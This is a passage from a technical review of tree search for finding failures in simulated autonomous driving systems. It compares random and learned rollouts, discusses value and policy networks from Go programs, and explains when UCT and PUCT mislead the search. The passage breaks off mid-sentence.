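Moss and colleagues tested the method on the highway-stopping scenario with the Intelligent Driver Model. The table shows results for 1,000 episodes. The MCTS rows show averages and standard deviations over five random seeds, and each PPO-only row is from a single run.

| Method | Input to the network | Episodes that fail (%) | First failure | Best log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
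| MCTS, random rollouts | – | 7.49 ± 13.18 | 29.8 ± 19.65 | 0.72 ± 1.13 |
| PPO alone | true state | 99.00 | 4 | −655.50 |
| MCTS, learned rollouts | true state | 98.20 ± 1.78 | 1 | 0.44 ± 1.59 |
| PPO alone | distance | 97.30 | 19 | −154.60 |
| MCTS, learned rollouts | distance | 99.10 ± 0.51 | 1 | 0.27 ± 1.38 |
| PPO alone | rate of change | 98.10 | 14 | −791.24 |
| MCTS, learned rollouts | rate of change | 100.00 ± 0.0 | 1 | −0.14 ± 1.10 |

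(A log-likelihood can be above zero because the disturbance model gives densities, which exceed one when the noise is very narrow, as the speed noise is in this scenario.)

Learned rollouts raised the search failure rate from 7.49% to between 98.2% and 100%, and made it much more consistent. With random rollouts, the failure rate depended heavily on the seed. One search at 31% and four at 1.6% would give the same average and standard deviation as the random-rollout results. A rate of 1.6% is slightly below that of random simulation.

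Learned rollouts did not help the search find a more likely failure. The most likely failure had an average log-likelihood of 0.72 with random rollouts and 0.44, 0.27 and −0.14 with learned ones, which makes it about 1.3 to 2.4 times as likely with random rollouts. With five seeds and standard deviations above one, this difference could easily be chance. But learned rollouts produced about 1,000 failures from which to take the most likely, compared with about 75 on average for random rollouts, so even a tie is a poor result. Random simulation averaged 1.20 with about 22 failures.

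The baseline also ran without reward shaping, while the searches with learned rollouts appear to have used it. With shaping, the search with random rollouts averaged a failure rate of 8.60% and a best log-likelihood of 1.18, so using shaping in both would slightly widen the gap in likelihood.

All three inputs worked about equally well, although the proxies leave out most of the state. A distance or a rate may be enough to time a disturbance well. Alternatively, the scenario may be so easy that the same large sensor error at every step causes a crash, in which case the input hardly matters. Testing a policy with no input would distinguish between these explanations, but Moss and colleagues did not do this.

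### The cost of training

Finding the first failure at episode 1 shows how good the trained policy was before the tree search began. The tree is almost empty at that point, so the first episode is essentially a run of the policy alone. If the policy finds a failure in 98% of runs, there is about a 90% chance that five searches will all find one in their first episode.

Training also took simulations, probably the 1,000 PPO episodes in the table. With distance as the input, PPO found its first failure in episode 19 and found failures in 973 of the 1,000 episodes. A policy that already found failures 97% of the time would almost never go its first 18 episodes without one, so these figures probably describe the training run itself, starting from an untrained network. If so, the whole method took 2,000 episodes rather than 1,000, and its first failure came in episode 4, 14 or 19, depending on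 the input. Random rollouts took 30 episodes on average to find their first failure, with a standard deviation of 20.

On this reading, PPO also learned very quickly. With the distance input, all but nine of the 981 episodes after its first failure also failed, and the other two inputs gave similar results. This again suggests that the scenario was easy. A harder one might need far more training, and if failures are very rare, the first phase may not find one to learn from.

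A fair comparison would give the search with random rollouts 2,000 episodes as well. If the tester can reuse the learned policy for ten searches of the same scenario, the 1,000 training episodes add only 100 to each search. But the policy may no longer cause failures after the system under test changes.

### What the tree adds to the policy

PPO alone already produced failures in 97% to 99% of its episodes, so adding the tree search hardly changed the failure rate. It lowered the rate by 0.8 points with the true state and raised it by just under two points with each of the proxies. A tester who only wanted many collisions could have stopped after the PPO phase.

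The tree made much more difference to likelihood. The best log-likelihood rose from between −791 and −155 with PPO alone to around zero with MCTS. One reason may be that almost every rollout now ends in a failure. Moss and colleagues set the failure bonus to zero, so the return of a failing path depends mainly on its log-likelihood. When nearly all paths fail, the search no longer has to compare misses and can spend its visits on more plausible failures. (A policy that nearly always succeeds can also score nodes badly, for reasons that come up later.)

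The size of the jump is still hard to explain. If the trained policy produces very unlikely disturbances and the tree controls only the first few steps, the log-likelihood of the whole path should stay low. Perhaps the collisions came so soon that the tree covered most of each episode, or perhaps the program calculated likelihoods differently in the two phases. Moss and colleagues do not report the lengths of the failing paths, which would help decide between these explanations. They also ran PPO only once for each input, so the spread of its results is unknown.

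This result is the opposite of the crosswalk result, where a trained network found more likely failures than MCTS. The two tests used different training methods, rewards and amounts of computation, so they do not show whether tree search or a trained policy is generally better at finding likely failures.

### Six scenarios with learned rollouts

Moss and colleagues also used learned rollouts in a final study of all six driving scenarios. They did not present it as a comparison with random rollouts, but their earlier tests of reward shaping cover the same scenarios with the Intelligent Driver Model. The table shows results from both studies, all with reward shaping.

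| Scenario | Episodes that fail, random rollouts (%) | Episodes that fail, learned rollouts (%) | Best log-likelihood, random rollouts | Best log-likelihood, learned rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing intersection | 34.09 ± 24.12 | 99.30 ± 0.92 | −206.82 ± 329.59 | −256.6 ± 186.33 |
| Head-on turn at T-junction | 17.08 ± 21.72 | 27.41 ± 29.71 | −32.57 ± 29.29 | −15.94 ± 16.69 |
| Left turn at T-junction | 74.94 ± 4.33 | 99.66 ± 0.21 | −44.76 ± 36.95 | −344.35 ± 174.27 |
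| Highway stopping | 8.60 ± 8.39 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 1.18 ± 0.94 | 0.64 ± 1.51 |
| Highway merging | 10.05 ± 15.91 | 99.96 ± 0.05 | −128.49 ± 191.29 | −311.45 ± 248.84 |
| Pedestrian crosswalk | 69.73 ± 11.43 | 99.86 ± 0.13 | −0.01 ± 0.52 | −4.60 ± 3.54 |

The average failure rate rose in all six scenarios and came close to 100% in five. The average best log-likelihood fell in five scenarios, but the spreads are so large that only the drops at the left turn and the crosswalk stand out. At the crosswalk, the best failure became about a hundred times less likely. Moss and colleagues fitted a model of sensor errors for each driving system in the final study. If they refitted it for the Intelligent Driver Model, the two studies' likelihoods are on slightly different scales.

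The head-on turn is the exception. The first failure came at episode 35.2 on average with random rollouts and at 110.67 with learned ones, and two of the five searches with learned rollouts seem to have found no failure in 1,000 episodes. An average of 110.67 is possible for three whole numbers but not for five, and the average first failure over all scenarios, 12.75, fits 28 searches but not 30. The average for random rollouts is consistent with a failure in all five searches.

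This also casts doubt on the only improvement in likelihood. The average log-likelihood over all scenarios is consistent with averaging over 30 searches, so the −15.94 for the head-on turn probably includes values for two searches that found no failure.

On the highway merge, rollouts from the learned policy found a failure in the first episode with every seed, whereas random rollouts needed hundreds of episodes.

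The final study also tested the Princeton driver model, another formula for following the car ahead, and a system that uses model predictive control. This third system plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. With learned rollouts, the average failure rate over the six scenarios was 87.7% for the Intelligent Driver Model, 71.6% for the Princeton model and 33.1% for the planning system. At the crossing intersection, the planning system failed in only 1.54% of episodes, and its first failure came at episode 43 on average.

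Moss and colleagues give no results with random rollouts for these two systems, so learned rollouts may still have helped. But the method evidently does not achieve a failure rate close to 100% on every system. The planning system is the most realistic of the three, so its results are more relevant to a tester than those for a simple car-following formula.

### A thousand failures or one failure a thousand times

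Moss and colleagues wanted more failures to better understand how severe the collisions were, which they measured by closing speed at impact. A higher failure rate helps only if the failures differ. A policy trained by PPO may settle on one way of causing a crash and repeat it with small variations. Corso and colleagues found in their driving tests that AST tends to rediscover the same types of failure even without learned rollouts.

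Moss and colleagues report the distribution of closing speeds with learned rollouts but not with random ones, so their results do not show whether learned rollouts found a wider range of failures. They could have checked this by comparing the two distributions, or by grouping similar failing paths and counting the groups.

The number of distinct collision paths a search finds does not measure how varied the vehicle's actions are. In the Hong Kong study, Li and colleagues added costs for uncomfortable and unrealistic driving, along with a bonus for new kinds of collision. Searches found an average of 428 new collision paths with the additional costs and 381 without them, but the vehicle's actions went from an almost even spread of dangerous manoeuvres to mostly hard braking. Li and colleagues consider this more realistic, and it may well be.

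### Rollouts in later work

Work following the 2021 study soon moved on to more demanding simulations. *An Efficient Framework for Modular Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment (MAVRA)* (Moss, 2022), a talk from the same group, describes tests of two neural networks that drive from camera images in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. It lists random noise, AST, the cross-entropy method and path planners as options for the search within an episode, but does not mention learned rollouts. The framework aims to save simulations mainly by choosing which scenarios to run, which is understandable with several scenarios and a computationally intensive simulator. The talk leaves open whether a policy trained on miss distance alone would work against a system that drives from images.

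The 2026 search by Li and colleagues shows that tree search is still used to find collisions, but its rollouts follow a fixed driver model, so it does not test learned rollouts. Its 85% is not comparable with the rates from the 2021 study by Moss and colleagues, because Li and colleagues seem to count the share of whole searches that produce a collision, while Moss and colleagues count the share of individual episodes that do.

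The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the central difficulty of such searches as finding physically plausible scenarios that expose failures. Learned rollouts clearly increased the number of failures found for the Intelligent Driver Model, but they did not measurably improve plausibility. A useful replication would train the policy on a stronger driving system and compare the best failures found after the same number of simulator steps, including those used in training.

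## How do value and policy networks change the search?

Learned rollouts find more failures, but each one still runs the simulator to the end of the episode. A value network can avoid most of that work by predicting the return from a given state to the end of the episode, so the search can stop at a new node and back up the prediction. A policy network indicates which disturbances to try first from each state, so the search wastes fewer visits on unpromising ones. Both ideas come from programs that play board games.

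### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion five games to none. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a search tree can cover only a tiny part of the possibilities.

AlphaGo's policy network trained on 30 million positions from human games and predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning then produced a stronger version. The value network learned to predict who would win when this stronger version played against itself. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the stronger policy network and took 15,000 times less computation.

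AlphaGo did not give up rollouts. It also played each new position to the end with a fast, weak policy and mixed the two scores:

$$V=(1-\lambda)\,v+\lambda z,$$

where $v$ is the network's prediction and $z$ the result of the rollout. An even mix, $\lambda=0.5$, won at least 95% of games against the other variants, including those that used only the network or only rollouts.

The mix suits Go because rollouts there take almost no time. The fast policy picks a move in two microseconds, so a 150-move rollout takes about a tenth as long as one evaluation of the policy network. In stress testing, rollouts are much slower than the network. With one-second simulator steps, a 44-step rollout takes 44 seconds and a network evaluation takes a few milliseconds, so a tester who copied the mix would have to run every rollout in full.

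A value network trained on stress-test episodes may overfit, as AlphaGo's did when it was trained on complete games. AlphaGo's network memorised the games' results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share a single outcome. Silver and colleagues fixed this by generating 30 million games and taking one position from each. Stress-test data can be similarly repetitive. A test with 2,000 episodes of 50 steps yields 100,000 states but only 2,000 outcomes, and many of those episodes share their opening disturbances.

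AlphaGo played better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the stronger one, presumably because humans consider a wider range of good moves. A policy trained to cause crashes may also consider too few options if it has settled on one way of causing them.

### The PUCT score

AlphaGo selects branches with a variant of a rule called PUCT. In the notation used for UCT, it takes the branch with the highest value of

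$$Q(s,x)+c\,P(s,x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,x)},$$

where $P(s,x)$ is the probability that the policy network gave to the branch when the search created the node. Suppose a node at the crosswalk has 16 visits, $c=1$, and $Q$ is a predicted chance of failure.

| Pedestrian's next move | $P$ | Visits | $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Speeds up | 0.30 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
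| Stops | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Turns back | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

PUCT has the pedestrian speed up, whereas UCT would have the pedestrian turn back because it tries every branch once before repeating any. If the mean values stayed the same, PUCT would not try turning back until the node had about 200 visits. This saves simulations if the policy network is right about that move.

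The rule needs care with ordinary AST returns, which are mostly negative. If the program gives an unvisited branch a mean of zero, as in the table, that branch looks better than one with a mean of −40, and the search goes back to trying every branch once. A tester can avoid this by starting each new branch at its parent's value. As in UCT, the constant $c$ also has to suit the scale of the return, which is a good reason to use a quantity between 0 and 1.

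### Training on the search's own results

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program with a simpler design. A single network outputs both a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. AlphaZero uses no human games and scores new positions with the network alone.

AlphaZero starts from random play and learns from its own searches. During training it runs 800 simulations for each move and converts the visit counts at the root into probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so a move with 400 visits gets 0.5. It draws its move from these probabilities, plays the game to the end and records the result $z$ as 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

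$$(z-v)^2-\sum_x \pi_x\log p_x+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pushes the predicted value towards the actual result, and the second pushes the policy towards the moves the search preferred. The last term, scaled by a constant $k$, keeps the network's weights small.

This works because a search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), new games are therefore slightly better than those already in the training data and gradually replace them. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the policy at the root, so the search still tries some moves the network rates poorly.

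In chess, the trained AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for the leading program, Stockfish, and did not lose any of their 100 games. This is encouraging for testers, who can run few simulations. But AlphaZero needed 44 million training games of chess. At 50 seconds per episode, that many simulations would take one machine about 70 years. A scenario with one car and one pedestrian is much simpler than chess and should need far fewer simulations.

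Stress testing also lacks the equal opponent that self-play provides. When a beginner plays itself, either side can win from the first game, so the results vary. The system under test, however, does not start out weak. If one random encounter in 5,700 ends in a failure, the first 1,000 episodes have only a 16% chance of containing one. Until the search finds a failure, the network can learn only from miss distances and likelihoods.

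### Candidates for continuous disturbances

AlphaZero's policy network gives a probability to each of 4,672 possible chess moves. At the crosswalk, a disturbance consists of six continuous numbers for each pedestrian, so a network cannot list every possible disturbance. It can instead output the parameters of a distribution, for example the mean and spread of a Gaussian. The program draws a few candidates from that distribution and makes each one a branch. It can use progressive widening to determine when to draw another.

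The candidates should then receive equal values of $P$, because disturbances to which the policy gives higher probability already turn up more often among them. Weighting the candidates by the policy as well would count those probabilities twice.

A small set of candidates can miss every disturbance that leads to a failure. If the policy gives those disturbances a total probability of 5%, a set of eight candidates misses all of them about 66% of the time, and a set of 20 about 36% of the time. Drawing part of the set from the disturbance model keeps ordinary disturbances available even if the policy no longer generates them.

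### What stopping at the leaf saves

A search with 2,000 iterations of 50 one-second steps takes 27.8 hours with full rollouts. If each new node lies six steps from the start, a program with a value network only has to simulate those six steps in each iteration.

| What each iteration runs | Simulator steps | Time for 2,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Replay to the node, then a full rollout | 50 | 27.8 hours |
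| Replay to the node, then the network | 6 | 3.3 hours |
| Saved state of the parent, one step, then the network | 1 | 33 minutes |
| Replay and network, with a full rollout every tenth time | 10.4 on average | 5.8 hours |

Loading saved states instead of replaying each path removes few steps from a search with full rollouts, but it removes five out of six when the network replaces the rollouts. The times leave out training and assume that resetting the simulator and loading a state take no time. If the program replays each path, replacing the rollouts saves 88,000 steps per search, or 1,760 full episodes. If the network needs 20,000 episodes of training, the tester has to use it for 12 searches before it has saved more episodes than its training took.

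### Predictions are not failures

A Go program can stop a simulation early and use the value network's estimate because it only has to choose a move, whereas a tester needs the whole path to a failure. If the search stops at a leaf six seconds into an episode and the network predicts a 90% chance of failure, the search still hasn't found a failure. One of the near mid-air collisions in the ACAS X tests came 36 seconds into the encounter, so a tree that ended at six seconds would not have reached it.

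To confirm a failure, the program has to simulate the remaining 44 steps, using a policy to choose the disturbances. If that policy causes a failure in one attempt out of five, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one and take just over seven minutes. A poor policy may never cause a failure, even if a failing path exists. The search also skips the 2,000 complete episodes that full rollouts would have run, any of which could have ended in a failure by chance. Running a full rollout every tenth time restores 200 of them.

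The other option is to choose one disturbance after a short search, move the root to the next state and search again, as in chess. With saved states, 40 iterations at each of 50 steps use the same 2,000 simulation steps. The program runs a complete path, but only one, and it chooses each disturbance on the basis of 40 visits.

### What should the network predict?

In Go, the result to predict is simply who wins. Failure search has at least three candidates.

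Predicting the expected return is the most direct way to replace a rollout, but the scales of the AST reward make the return hard to learn. With the crosswalk penalties, a miss by 20 m returns about −30,000. A 1% error in that value is 300 points, while two failures may differ by only ten. Training that minimises squared error will therefore mostly reduce errors on the misses, and the network will learn little about which failures are more plausible. The expected return also depends on the policy that chose the disturbances. If random disturbances rarely cause a failure, even a perfect prediction of their average return mostly reflects misses.

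The chance of failure avoids the problem of scale, but it does not identify the most likely path to failure. Suppose one state leads to failure along a single path with a probability of one in 1,000, and another along 1,000 paths with a probability of one in 100,000 each. The second state's chance of failure is 1%, ten times the first's, but each of its paths is 100 times less likely than the first state's single path.

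The best reachable log-likelihood matches the AST objective exactly. It satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\max_x\big[\log p(x\mid s)+V^*(s')\big],$$

with $V^*=0$ at a failure and $-\infty$ at any other end of an episode. The difficulty is finding correct values to train on. The best failure found so far from a state shows only that $V^*$ is at least that high, and a state from which the search has found no failure has no usable value at all. A practical compromise would be a network with two outputs, one for the chance of failure and one for the log-likelihood of the best failure found.

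Whatever it predicts, the network needs an input that puts similar situations close together. The list of seeds that MCTS-SA stores does not do this, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. A network could memorise the lists it has seen, but the tree already stores those results, and for a new list the network could only guess an average. The disturbances themselves are informative, since two slightly different accelerations usually lead to similar states. If the simulator reports the disturbances that each seed produced, the program can use them as the input. Otherwise, it can use a proxy such as miss distance.

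### Learning the chance of failure

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, built a search for driving failures around the chance of failure. They write $v(s)$ for the probability that an episode fails from state $s$ under the disturbance model. It is 1 in a failure state, 0 if the episode ends safely, and otherwise

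$$v(s)=\sum_x p(x\mid s)\,v(s').$$

The same function also provides a policy for choosing disturbances:

$$\pi(x\mid s)=\frac{p(x\mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)} .$$

Suppose another driver accelerates suddenly with probability 0.001, which leads to a state with a 50% chance of failure, while every other action leads to a state with a 0.1% chance of failure. Then $v(s)$ is about 0.0015, and the policy picks the acceleration about a third of the time. Corso and colleagues prove that with an exact $v$, every episode ends in a failure and each failing path occurs in proportion to its natural probability.

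The formula requires the program to know the next state after each disturbance. Without a model to predict these states, the program must run 28 simulator steps for every step of the episode, one for each possible disturbance.

They tested a car turning left into traffic. With one other car, they divided the possible positions and speeds into a grid and calculated $v$ by working backwards from collisions. Each car has 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 between them. Five cars would have about $6\times10^{14}$, so they solved the problem separately for the tested car and each of the other four, then combined the results:

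$$\tilde v(s)=w_0(s)\,v_{\text{base}}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i(s)\,v_i(s^{(i)}).$$

Here $v_i$ is the solution for car $i$ alone. One small network learns the weights $w$, and another learns $v_{\text{base}}$ for cases that the pairs do not explain.

These networks were trained on full simulations that used the current estimate to choose disturbances. This makes dangerous disturbances more common than they are under the disturbance model, so each failure is weighted by its probability under that model divided by its probability under the policy. In the example, the sudden acceleration would multiply a failure's weight by about 0.003.

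| Method | Two cars: episodes that fail (%) | Two cars: log-likelihood | Five cars: episodes that fail (%) | Five cars: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0.8 | −0.311 | 0.11 | −0.437 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0 | −5.291 | 3.3 | −7.374 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9 | −0.452 | 0.27 | −0.436 |
| Learned chance of failure | 16.7 | −0.656 | 22.2 | −0.947 |

With the learned function, the search found failures about 20 times as often as random simulation with two cars and about 200 times as often with five. Corso and colleagues describe the gain over their importance-sampling baselines as one to two orders of magnitude. That matches the gain over the cross-entropy method, but the gain over sampling all disturbances with equal probability was only about threefold with two cars and sevenfold with five.

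The log-likelihoods appear to be averages per step. In the two-car test, choosing evenly among the seven disturbances would give an average of −5.27 per step, almost exactly the value in the table. Small differences therefore add up over a path. A typical path is about 30 times less likely than one from random simulation over the ten steps of the two-car failure that Corso and colleagues illustrate, and about 16,000 times less likely over the 19 steps of their five-car example.

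An exact $v$ would leave no gap, because the failures found by random simulation already follow the natural distribution of failures. The gap and the failure rates of around 20% suggest that the estimates were well short of exact, although some starting positions in the two-car test may also have had no reachable failure. Even so, the results are good evidence that a learned function of the state can guide a search to failures. The method used no tree, and Corso and colleagues did not compare it with MCTS.

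### Reinforcement learning against tree search at the crosswalk

Koren and colleagues did compare MCTS with a policy network, which they trained by trust region policy optimisation. The network chose disturbances directly, again without a tree. The scores in the table are sums of the substitute reward $-\log(1+M)$, so they measure plausibility only roughly.

| Scenario | MCTS steps, as published | MCTS steps, average run | Network steps | MCTS score | MCTS score without sensor noise | Network score |
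|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the road | 491 million | 4.91 million | 800,000 | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m farther back | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The published step counts for MCTS are misleading. Koren and colleagues averaged the steps over 100 runs and then multiplied by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. They did not do this for the network, although its training also involves chance. For a single run, MCTS took about six times as many steps as the network in the first scenario and 16 times as many in the third, but in the second the network took 43 times as many steps as MCTS. The claim that the network needed less than 1% of the steps MCTS did is wrong for the second scenario even with the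 published figures, which give 43%.

The second scenario is easy because a pedestrian who keeps walking gets hit. A search with random rollouts finds this collision almost at once, while a search guided by a network has to train the network first.

The step counts also measure different things, because MCTS steps are counted until a rollout first produces a collision with a pedestrian, while the network's steps seem to be counted until training settles on a solution. A search of 2,000 iterations with 100 steps per episode takes at most 200,000 steps, so the averages in the millions probably cover many successive searches, with the program choosing one disturbance after each.

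The network's advantage in plausibility is more convincing. It scored higher in all three scenarios, even after Koren and colleagues removed the penalty for sensor noise from the MCTS paths. Removing the penalty narrowed the gap in the first scenario from 69 points to nine, so most of that gap came from noise. A gap of 52 points remained in the scenario with two pedestrians. A single seed sets both pedestrians' movements, so MCTS cannot keep a useful movement by one without also keeping the other's.

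The network could adjust each disturbance separately and received the positions and speeds as input. A tree search guided by a network would have the same advantages.

### One network for many starting conditions

Training adds less computation per search if the same network works from many starting points. Koren and Kochenderfer tested this at the crosswalk by varying five quantities: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the car's distance, and both speeds. Splitting each range in two gives 32 regions, and splitting it in three gives 243, so running a separate search for each region soon becomes impractical.

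The recurrent network receives only the previous disturbance at each step, so it does not need the simulator's state. One version is trained separately for each starting point. The general version also receives the starting conditions as input and is trained on randomly chosen ones.

| Method | Starts with a collision, out of 32 | Average score of collisions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
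| Network that sees the state, one per start | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| General recurrent network, same starts | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| General recurrent network, anywhere in each region | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

The separate recurrent networks found collisions from nine more starts than MCTS, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The general network's lead of four starts could be due to chance. Its result of 32 out of 32 is not comparable with the other rows, because it could choose the most favourable start in each region. The average scores are also hard to compare, because each covers only the starts where that method succeeded, so a method that also finds collisions from the hard starts may get a lower average.

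The general network's best collision is stronger evidence because it was more plausible than any failure the other methods found at the same 32 points, even though the network had not trained on those points in particular. A value network that received the starting conditions could probably share what it learned across them in the same way.

Training still took a lot of computation. Koren and Kochenderfer describe a batch as 500,000 steps, but also as 1,000 episodes of up to 50 steps, which is at most 50,000 steps. The general network settled after about 100 batches, so it used between about 5 and 50 million steps. If each step took one second, training would take between two months and a year and a half.

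### Direct tests of a guided tree

A brief literature search found no experiment that uses a value network to evaluate the leaves of a tree search for failures. One may exist, but recent work on tree search mostly leaves out value networks, and vice versa. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) listed tree search and deep reinforcement learning as separate methods. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an early example of the latter, uses A3C and double DQN, which both estimate values but choose the system's inputs without building a tree.

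The 2026 Hong Kong study by Li and colleagues uses tree search without a policy or value network. Its traffic simulator can save and restore states, so a search that stopped at the leaves could run with the least computation listed in the table above. Li and colleagues instead narrow the search by subtracting the exploration bonus, rather than adding it, deep in the tree or once a node and its children have enough visits. This favours branches that have already done well over many visits, whereas PUCT can favour a branch before it has been simulated.

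Recent work uses AST and MCTS to find changes in wording that make language-model planners fail. *ProbeLLM* (2026) also searches for language-model failures, with each node holding a test case. It selects nodes by their observed failure rates and by how little it has explored them. Neither application involves a vehicle or aircraft in a physical simulation, and a test case that needs only one answer from a model has no long rollout for a value network to replace.

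The 2021 driving study by Moss and colleagues came closest to a direct test. PPO uses an estimate of each state's expected return to calculate advantages, so their training probably produced a usable value function along with the policy. They used only the policy, in rollouts that ran to the end. Using the value estimate at the leaves would have required little more than changing the backup, with no extra training episodes.

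## When do rollouts and networks mislead the search?

Rollouts and networks score branches that the search has barely explored, and either can be wrong. If a score is too high, the search visits the branch, and further simulations usually expose the error. A score that is too low is harder to correct because the search then runs few simulations in that branch.

### A branch dropped after one bad estimate

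Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a node has two branches. Branch A leads to near misses with an average return of 0.9. Branch B contains the failure, but its only rollout missed it and returned 0.1. If A's mean stays at 0.9, UCT comes back to B at the first visit count $N$ for which

$$0.1+c\sqrt{\log N}\;>\;0.9+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N-1}} .$$

With $c=0.3$, this takes about 1,750 visits. A search with 2,000 iterations would therefore try B a second time if the choice were at the root, but not at a node that gets only 100 visits. If the second try also returned 0.1, the third would come after about 1.5 million visits.

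PUCT's bonus grows with the square root of the number of visits instead of the logarithm, so it can recover much sooner. With $c=1.5$ and a prior of 0.1 for B, it tries B a second time after about 150 visits and a third time after about 310. With a prior of 0.01, the second try comes after about 11,800 visits, nearly six times the number in the whole search. A network that outputs both a policy and a value may well underrate B in both, and then the low prior delays the visits that would correct the low value.

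With a larger exploration constant, UCT returns to B sooner, after 20 visits at $c=0.6$ instead of 1,750. The extra exploration takes few visits when there are two branches, because a truly bad branch gets only about four of 2,000. With 320 branches at the root, as in the aircraft searches, nearly four visits to each bad branch would use more than half of the search.

Another remedy is to start B with an estimate that one rollout cannot change much. Gelly and Silver did this for Go in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007), treating a learned estimate as if it came from a set number of earlier visits. If B started at 0.8 with a weight of ten visits, the bad rollout would lower its mean only to 0.74, and UCT with $c=0.3$ would return to B after about 230 visits. A wrong starting estimate with the same weight would also take longer to correct.

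### Delays that compound

A failure may lie behind several such choices in a row. The chain in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* is the worst case, since stopping looks better than continuing at every step until the search has reached the end once. Orseau and Munos extended the analysis to PUCT. If the network gives both actions the same prior, a chain of $D$ steps takes at least

$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD/2)\rfloor}}$$

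simulations. For 20 steps and $c=4$, the formula gives $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, although trying every path would take only about a million simulations. (They print a larger number, which does not follow from their formula.) A network that favours continuing would shorten the search, and one that favours stopping would make it even longer.

For ten steps, the same formula gives a minimum of two simulations, which is too low to be useful for short chains. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) tested UCT on a tree of this kind and found that UCT began to choose the misleading early branches at a depth of ten.

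Coquelin and Munos also proposed a safer rule, which multiplies the exploration bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps. At the first choice in a ten-step tree, the factor is about 4,750, so the search tries both actions almost equally often for a very long time, even if one is obviously useless. For episodes of 50 steps, the rule requires far too many simulations.

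### Failures only a few steps away

UCT can also miss a failure close to the root. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman showed this in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), using positions they call search traps. A level-$k$ trap is a position, reached by a bad move, from which the opponent can force a win within $k$ of their own moves. In 200 grandmaster games, the player could move into a trap of level five or less in about 12% of the positions after 47 half-moves.

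UCT could search as many nodes as an exhaustive search needs to identify the trap. The table shows UCT's scores for moves in one position for each level, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A perfect search would give every trap move −1.

| Level of the trap | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
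| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

More simulations did not reliably help. Ramanujan and colleagues also started UCT inside the traps, so that every iteration passed through the losing position. UCT soon identified the level-3 trap, but its score for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15 after ten times the effort of an exhaustive search. In the level-5 trap, it spent about 70% of its time on positions more than five moves deep, beyond the point where the win was certain.

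In stress testing, the search acts as a chess opponent looking for a short win against the system under test. This is easier than in chess because the system has only one response to each disturbance, so the search needs a single path to failure instead of an answer to every possible reply. But averaging over many harmless continuations can still hide a single failing one, as it can in chess.

A tester can guard against this by trying every short sequence of disturbances from a few suspicious states. With five possible disturbances and five steps, each state has 3,125 sequences, which take about 3,900 simulator steps if the program can save states. That is about 4% of the steps in a search with 2,000 full 50-step episodes. A complete check is impossible with continuous disturbances, but a coarse grid may still catch failures that do not depend on exact values.

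### Stronger rollouts, worse rankings

In Go, a rollout policy that plays better can make the search worse, even though a learned policy should make bad estimates less common. Gelly and Silver found this on a 9×9 board with a policy they trained through self-play. With little added randomness, it won over 90% of its games against the hand-written rules that MoGo used in its rollouts. MoGo was then the strongest program on that board. They then ran the same tree search with each policy's rollouts against the program GnuGo, using 5,000 simulations per move.

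| Rollout policy | Games won against GnuGo (%) |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 8.88 ± 0.42 |
| Learned policy | 9.38 ± 1.9 |
| MoGo's hand-written rules | 48.62 ± 1.1 |

The learned policy was hardly better than random moves, and it predicted the outcomes of 200 hand-labelled positions less accurately than MoGo's rules did. Gelly and Silver suggest that each policy produces its own distribution of games, and that predictions get worse if this distribution is skewed towards unlikely outcomes. The same learned knowledge helped when they used it to set the starting values of new branches, raising the win rate against a stronger setting of GnuGo from 60% to 69%. Later simulations can correct a starting value, whereas a biased rollout policy adds the same bias to every simulation.

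Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, trained policies to reduce that bias directly. If $z$ is the result of a rollout and $V^*(s)$ the result of perfect play from position $s$, they minimise the average over positions of

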